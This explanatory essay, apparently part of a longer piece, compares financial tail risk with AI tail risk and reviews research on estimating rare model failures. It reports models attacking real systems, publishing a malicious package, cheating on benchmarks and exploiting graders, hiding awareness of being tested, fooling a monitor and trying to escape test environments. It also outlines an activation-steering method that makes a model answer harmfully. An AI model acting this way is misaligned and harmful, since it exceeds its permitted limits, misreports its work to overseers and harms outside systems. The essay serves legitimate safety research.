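Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five fairly small, freely available models 313 harmful questions. When each model gave one answer per question, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully, so someone choosing between them on this test would have seen no difference. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%.

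Few developers can afford 10,000 answers to every question. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a technique that makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

1. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages.
2. They add this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes it more willing to answer harmfully.
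3. They adjust this unsafe model to stay close to the original, for example by switching back to the original partway through an answer.
4. They sample answers from the unsafe model, and another model judges which ones are harmful.
5. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe one.

For k sampled answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

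where the sum runs over the harmful answers x, p is the original model's probability of writing x, and q is the unsafe model's.

Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model answers it harmfully half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 will be harmful. If each of those 250 was 5,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe model than from the original, the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

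In experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimates matched those from direct sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to check by direct sampling, but the variation shows that the estimate for one phrasing of a question is little help in predicting the estimate for another.

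They also used 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was an easy test, though, because they split the rewrites at random, so almost every question in the 70% also had other versions in the 30%.

The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and most companies that sell models keep these private. The unsafe model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the added activations don't make more common, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

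### Approaching a rare response in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only a model's prompts and responses, so a customer could apply it to a commercial model. The paper examines severe resource consumption in twelve models, measured by how often a prompt sets off an extremely long response, which wastes computing time and money. It also measures endless repetition in ten of the models.

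They made the prompts from random strings of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the method worked as follows:

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, and kept a change only if the new response also had at least 878 tokens. This gave them a new group of 1,000.
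3. The longest tenth of that group had at least 1,719 tokens. They repeated the process from there, and the longest tenth of the next group had at least 8,118.
4. In the group built from those, 33.5% of the responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such response, which is too few for a useful estimate.

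OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, had an estimated chance of 1.3%. Phi-4-reasoning, an open model, passed 20,000 tokens on all of the first 200 prompts. Eshra and colleagues' average estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they did not validate the method for much rarer events.

Some estimates shifted by up to two orders of magnitude when Eshra and colleagues changed how they generated the random prompts. Two recent models had similar estimated chances of endless repetition with one set of prompts, 5.7% and 5.0%, but 0.6% and 0.09% with another. The researchers therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

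### Scoring estimates of one in a billion

To test a method on much rarer events, researchers need cases where they know the true probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used very small models, with one to four layers, that other researchers had already run on 4.3 billion random inputs. The rare event was the model picking one particular next token, which is harmless. Its true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

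Some methods often gave an estimate of zero because they found no input that caused the event. On a logarithmic scale, zero is infinitely wrong, which makes it impossible to average a method's errors. Parulekar and Liu proposed a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with the integral running from q to p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how large the penalty is for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

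The best method depended on α. Like Eshra and colleagues' method, Parulekar and Liu's works in stages, but it searches the model's activations instead of its prompts. With α at 1.5, it beat the alternatives on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, an older method won because it tends to overestimate. A developer therefore has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed disaster before choosing a method.

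The older method came from Wu and Hilton, who had also worked on an earlier proposal, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The center hoped to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the chance is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If they tend to occur together, as defaults did in the mortgage pools, the chance could be far higher. When the center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

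### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a more direct method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
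4. Have a grading model count each known kind, and use its share of the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Across several releases, the real rate of some kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where both methods had given a prediction. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 kinds of misbehavior tracked, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than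 assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, and less to changes in what users asked. They think OpenAI's engineers can probably fix those differences.

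According to OpenAI, the simulation also can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure as common as model A's would appear about ten times in a million replies, if the grader recognized it. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause problems and then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does.

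Simulation is harder when a model can act, for example by editing files or sending messages. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the responses from files and services. When OpenAI gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code and other records, a third model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

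### When the situation is new

All of these methods assume that testers know what kinds of query the model will receive. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same source, and Williams and colleagues use conversations with an older model. The methods also need a person or program to recognize failures, and they assume that rare failures resemble the ones testers can already produce. Jones and colleagues rely on this last assumption when they extend their line, and Angell and colleagues do so when they assume the unsafe model fails as the original would.

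A new kind of situation breaks the first assumption, and often the others too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In September, Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident. In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet.

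Anthropic had described milder forms of this recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything so severe. The company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs, so a forecaster would have had little data to extrapolate from.

Even good figures on the mild form might have misled a forecaster. Looking back, Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in 2.0% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training and 2.5% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic later simulated a similar hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, so the model with the slightly lower mild rate had a much higher severe rate. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that the mild rate predicts the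 severe one.

The failure was also hard to recognize. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

But the main problem was that Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. More queries of the usual kinds would not have helped. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that if old conversations don't trigger a failure that a model's new abilities make possible, even corrected sampling will miss it.

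The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on what testers count. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million records of its models' work, or one in 120 million. In its first search, of about 141,000 hacking exercises in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, it found three, or one in 47,000. The rate for Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise was 82%, so the behavior was common in one particular situation that rarely arose.

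Anthropic cautions that the program running its simulation tried to provoke bad behavior, and that models were right when they concluded they were in a simulation, though whether models behave differently when tested is a separate problem. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use, but a developer choosing between two models may not need to know. If the situation came up once in 10 million tasks and the simulated rates held, Mythos 5 would cause severe harm about once in 12 million tasks and Mythos 5.1 about once in 30 million. If it came up ten times as often, both would cause severe harm ten times as often, and Mythos 5.1 would still be the safer choice in that situation.

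## Where the comparison between finance and AI breaks down

Buyers of puts pay the seller to bear the risk of a crash, but an AI model gets no such reward for having a rare, dangerous disposition. Selecting models by score therefore favors the disposition only if its cause also raises scores on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, selection neither favors nor penalizes it.

### When a dangerous habit raises the score

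Skipping checks can work like a premium. Suppose two coding agents take a timed test, and one spends six minutes of every hour checking that files are safe to delete or overwrite. The other never checks, so it finishes about 11% more tasks. If none of the files in the test matter, the careless agent just looks faster.

Exploiting the grader can bring a much larger gain. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents passed tasks on several tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. The files for some problems still contained the correct solution, which an agent could look up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had deliberately cheated on 73% of 49 problems that it passed. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 13 fewer, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. A company that compared the two scores would have preferred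 Fable 5, mostly because of its cheating. Luo and colleagues caution that the models may not have had equal access to the solutions, which could explain part of the difference.

The premium on a put depends on what buyers will pay, but the reward for cheating on an AI test depends on how well the test is built. A tester who finds a loophole can remove almost all the reward for using it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long engineering projects, found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code.

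Training can also reward cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns high scores. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this comparison only suggestive because it covers one family of models. The rates come from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no exploits, so a high score doesn't require them.

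Cheating on a coding test is a common, minor fault, but models that learn to cheat may also develop rarer, worse faults. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then gave it a hacking exercise that it couldn't complete honestly. In 38% of runs, it attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did so.

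### When a dangerous habit only goes unpunished

Competition in finance favors strategies with hidden tail risk, but training does not seem to have favored the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's attack on real systems. Mythos 5 argued its way around a rule in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen.

Anthropic's choice between two versions of the model may have made the problem worse, though. It had trained one version partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers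 leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

This is probably the closest known case in AI to the argument from selection. A visible advantage decided the choice, and the tests were too noisy to show the difference in risk. But the risk may not have produced the advantage. Employees may have liked the model because it asked fewer questions. Anthropic had feared that the omitted exercises made the model lazy, but it no longer thinks so. It might have been able to get a usable model without the added recklessness, whereas a put seller can't earn the premium without taking the risk.

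### Eicher's simulation

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied what selection does when harmful traits have no direct advantage. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but raises the score. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation, and the harm itself does not affect copying.

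The quality of the test is the correlation ρ between the two numbers. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

That is 25% for a test unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 10% for a good test (ρ = 0.8), and 0% for a perfect one.

With the useless test, the deceptive share rose from 25% to 34.7%. The average true value stayed close to zero, so selection did not make the models noticeably more harmful overall. It removed beliefs that lowered the score, both good and bad, so more of the remaining harm was of the kind that passes the test. Making copying depend more strongly on the score hardly changed the outcome, with the deceptive share ending between 19% and 21% in runs that varied only this.

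A version with three overlapping clusters of beliefs (benign, neutral and deceptive) gave a more alarming result. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final deceptive share was 32%. But the 10% counts beliefs by the cluster they came from, while the 32% counts every belief that does harm and raises the score, including many from the neutral cluster. If each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.5 on both numbers, and the other 90% of beliefs were split evenly between benign and neutral, about 24% would already count as deceptive before any selection. The rise from 25% to 34.7% in the simpler version is therefore the fairer measure of what selection does.

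When the test gradually improved, the deceptive share ended 4.4 percentage points lower than in the baseline, but the models' scores also fell. Only a combination of improving tests, new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, and random changes to the models reduced deception (by 8.7 points) without lowering scores. New questions alone reduced the models' true value.

The simulation includes nothing rare or catastrophic, so it covers only part of the argument. But it shows how selection by a poor test can leave hidden harm in place even when nothing rewards the harm.

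### Different motives behind the same behavior

The 2025 behavioral selection model applies similar reasoning to an AI's motives. Training reinforces actions that score well, along with whatever in the AI led to those actions. Very different motives can lead to the same actions, so training can't select between them.

Suppose a model in training fixes a bug and passes every test. It may want the code to work, or it may only want a high score. It may have an unrelated long-term goal and do well so that the company releases it and it can pursue that goal later. Or it may have a patchwork of habits that happen to earn high scores. After release, a model that wants the code to work will probably keep fixing bugs. One that wants high scores may fake results when it can, and one with a long-term goal may try to gain power.

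Grading errors can even favor the wrong motive over the one developers want. If one of the tests is wrong, a model that aims to write working code will fail it, while a model that aims for a high score will write whatever the test accepts.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had made a similar argument earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote that any AI seeking influence would do well in training, because that is a good way to gain influence. He did not know how often such motives would arise.

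Developers also select among models, which can help or backfire. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses offering a model real control over its own score in a sealed environment. A model that only wants a high score now may take the offer and reveal its motive. But if developers keep training until no model takes it, they may get one that has learned to distrust the offer or wait for a better chance. A developer that keeps finding bad motives must release a model it knows is flawed, train away the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. Cautious fund managers face similar pressure when their rivals sell tail risk.

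According to a 2026 clarification of the behavioral selection model, cheating alone doesn't reveal why an AI cheats. An AI that cheats out of habit is unlikely to try anything drastic in a new situation, but a more capable AI that wants high scores might. The clarification also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which could change an AI's motives after training and might matter most. Today's AIs also fall well short of the best possible score, partly because they never try many of the tricks that training would reward. The model therefore describes a pressure on motives but can't predict which motives an AI will have.

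### When the record depends on who is watching

The argument's first premise is that a record of past gains usually doesn't include the loss. In finance, this is mostly due to chance. People do behave differently when a measurement has consequences, as the German banks did when their risk estimates affected their capital, but the timing of a market crash doesn't depend on when auditors are checking. An AI that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, however, could have a clean record no matter how long the test is.

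The rule of three gives a weaker guarantee when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of them. Then 3,000 tests without a failure count as only 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognizes every test, a clean record puts no limit on the failure rate.

Models are getting better at recognizing tests, and they don't always mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite work by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the institute's researchers asked after each test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older model, so a developer who counted only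 unprompted remarks would have thought that awareness was falling.

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether researchers could detect this awareness inside a model. They trained an open model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of tool they used to read the model's internal activity reliably predicted the sign. The model mainly recognized exam-style questions. It marked 99.7% of the questions in one general-knowledge test, but none of the tasks in a test of harmful actions by AI agents.

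Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was in a test, which in some cases made the model more likely to take harmful actions. Donnelly and colleagues cite other research in which adding or removing such statements had little or no effect on the answers of open models.

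A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it might do things there that it wouldn't do elsewhere. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 appeared to treat everything as simulated in 76% of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the rest, it reasoned that the people it met were bots or actors. But developers can't rely on a model to behave better outside a simulation, as Mythos 5's attack on real systems shows.

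### Staging the rare event

The second premise is that people choose based on a record shorter than the usual wait for the loss. AI developers can avoid the wait by recreating a rare situation and testing a model in it many times. Anthropic put its models through the same kind of hacking exercise 150 times, whereas an investor can't rerun October 1987 to see what her fund manager would do. If a model fails in 2% of such situations, 150 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, even if the situation arises only once in 10 million ordinary tasks.

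Developers can also replay an incident and change one detail at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website, believing it was part of an exercise. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model continued to access the site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the site belonged to an established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behavior apparently depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it thought the target was real.

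Developers can retrain the model. In one exercise, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its test environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that much of the difference came from removing training tasks that rewarded cheating, but has not confirmed this.

Staged tests work less well for the most serious risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI. A model given such work can therefore reasonably guess that it is being tested.

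Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, prefers to compare AI training to animal breeding because developers can shape a model deliberately. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a far more pessimistic writer on AI risk who often compares training to natural selection. Christiano thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, the resulting humans would quite likely have those traits across the range of current human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them carefully ran the breeding program, he expects it would plausibly break down only far beyond human abilities.

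Critics of the comparison answer that breeders start with an animal they know well and still get results they didn't want. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. AI developers know much less about their starting point, so they may miss more side effects. But they can specify the behavior they want with billions of examples, which breeders can't do. The comparison gives some reason for optimism about traits that developers check for, and much less about traits they don't.

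### Copies that fail together

The third premise is that the loss comes too late, or falls on other people, and so doesn't undo the selection of risky strategies. Whether this holds for AI depends largely on whether failures happen one at a time.

A stock market crash hits all put sellers at once, and copies of one AI model have even more in common than put sellers do. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same exercise. Suppose a false alarm puts 10,000 copies of a model in the same dangerous situation on the same day. If 82% of them act as Mythos 5 did in the simulated exercise, 8,200 will do severe harm, possibly before anyone can react.

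If the same situations come up one at a time over several years, it helps that all copies of a model are identical, because the developer can withdraw or retrain every copy after the first failure. Banks had no such remedy, and many of those that lost most in 1998 lost heavily again ten years later. After Anthropic discovered its incidents, it added similar situations to its standard tests for new models. The third premise is therefore weaker in AI than in finance for failures that people notice and survive.

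Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a point at which society depends so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Until then, AIs that seek influence have reason to make themselves useful. After that point, they may have more to gain from a catastrophe. Christiano expects one to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are least able to respond. He also thinks that if people handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

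Economists could study the crashes of 1987, 1998 and 2008 because the world went on afterwards. If a catastrophe leaves nobody able to study it, no record that anyone examines will include it, however long the record is.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that people must get the first critical attempt at AI alignment right. But Christiano thinks they can learn from experiments and smaller failures beforehand, and he reads Yudkowsky as denying this. He worries more about incentives, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures may not force them to solve it in time.

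### A risk without a price

The fourth premise is that the strategy is worse than its rivals once the loss is counted. This was hard to establish for crash insurance because the premium may be fair pay for the risk, but buyers and sellers at least agree on a price. No comparable market prices an AI model's rare failures, which may harm people who never chose the model, such as the owners of the systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package. A model's higher score therefore does not show that anyone has weighed the risk and decided the gain justifies it.

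A loss that nobody can recover from also differs from the tail seller's 90% loss. Long-run growth is calculated from the logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain in ordinary years can make up for losing everything. Even a 0.1% chance of such a loss each year adds up to about 10% over a century. Samuelson would still say that people may reasonably accept this risk if they value the gains enough, but an investor who accepts it risks only her own money.

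AI developers may not have to accept tail risk in exchange for better performance as often as put sellers do. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, yet it caused severe harm in the hacking exercise less than half as often as Mythos 5.
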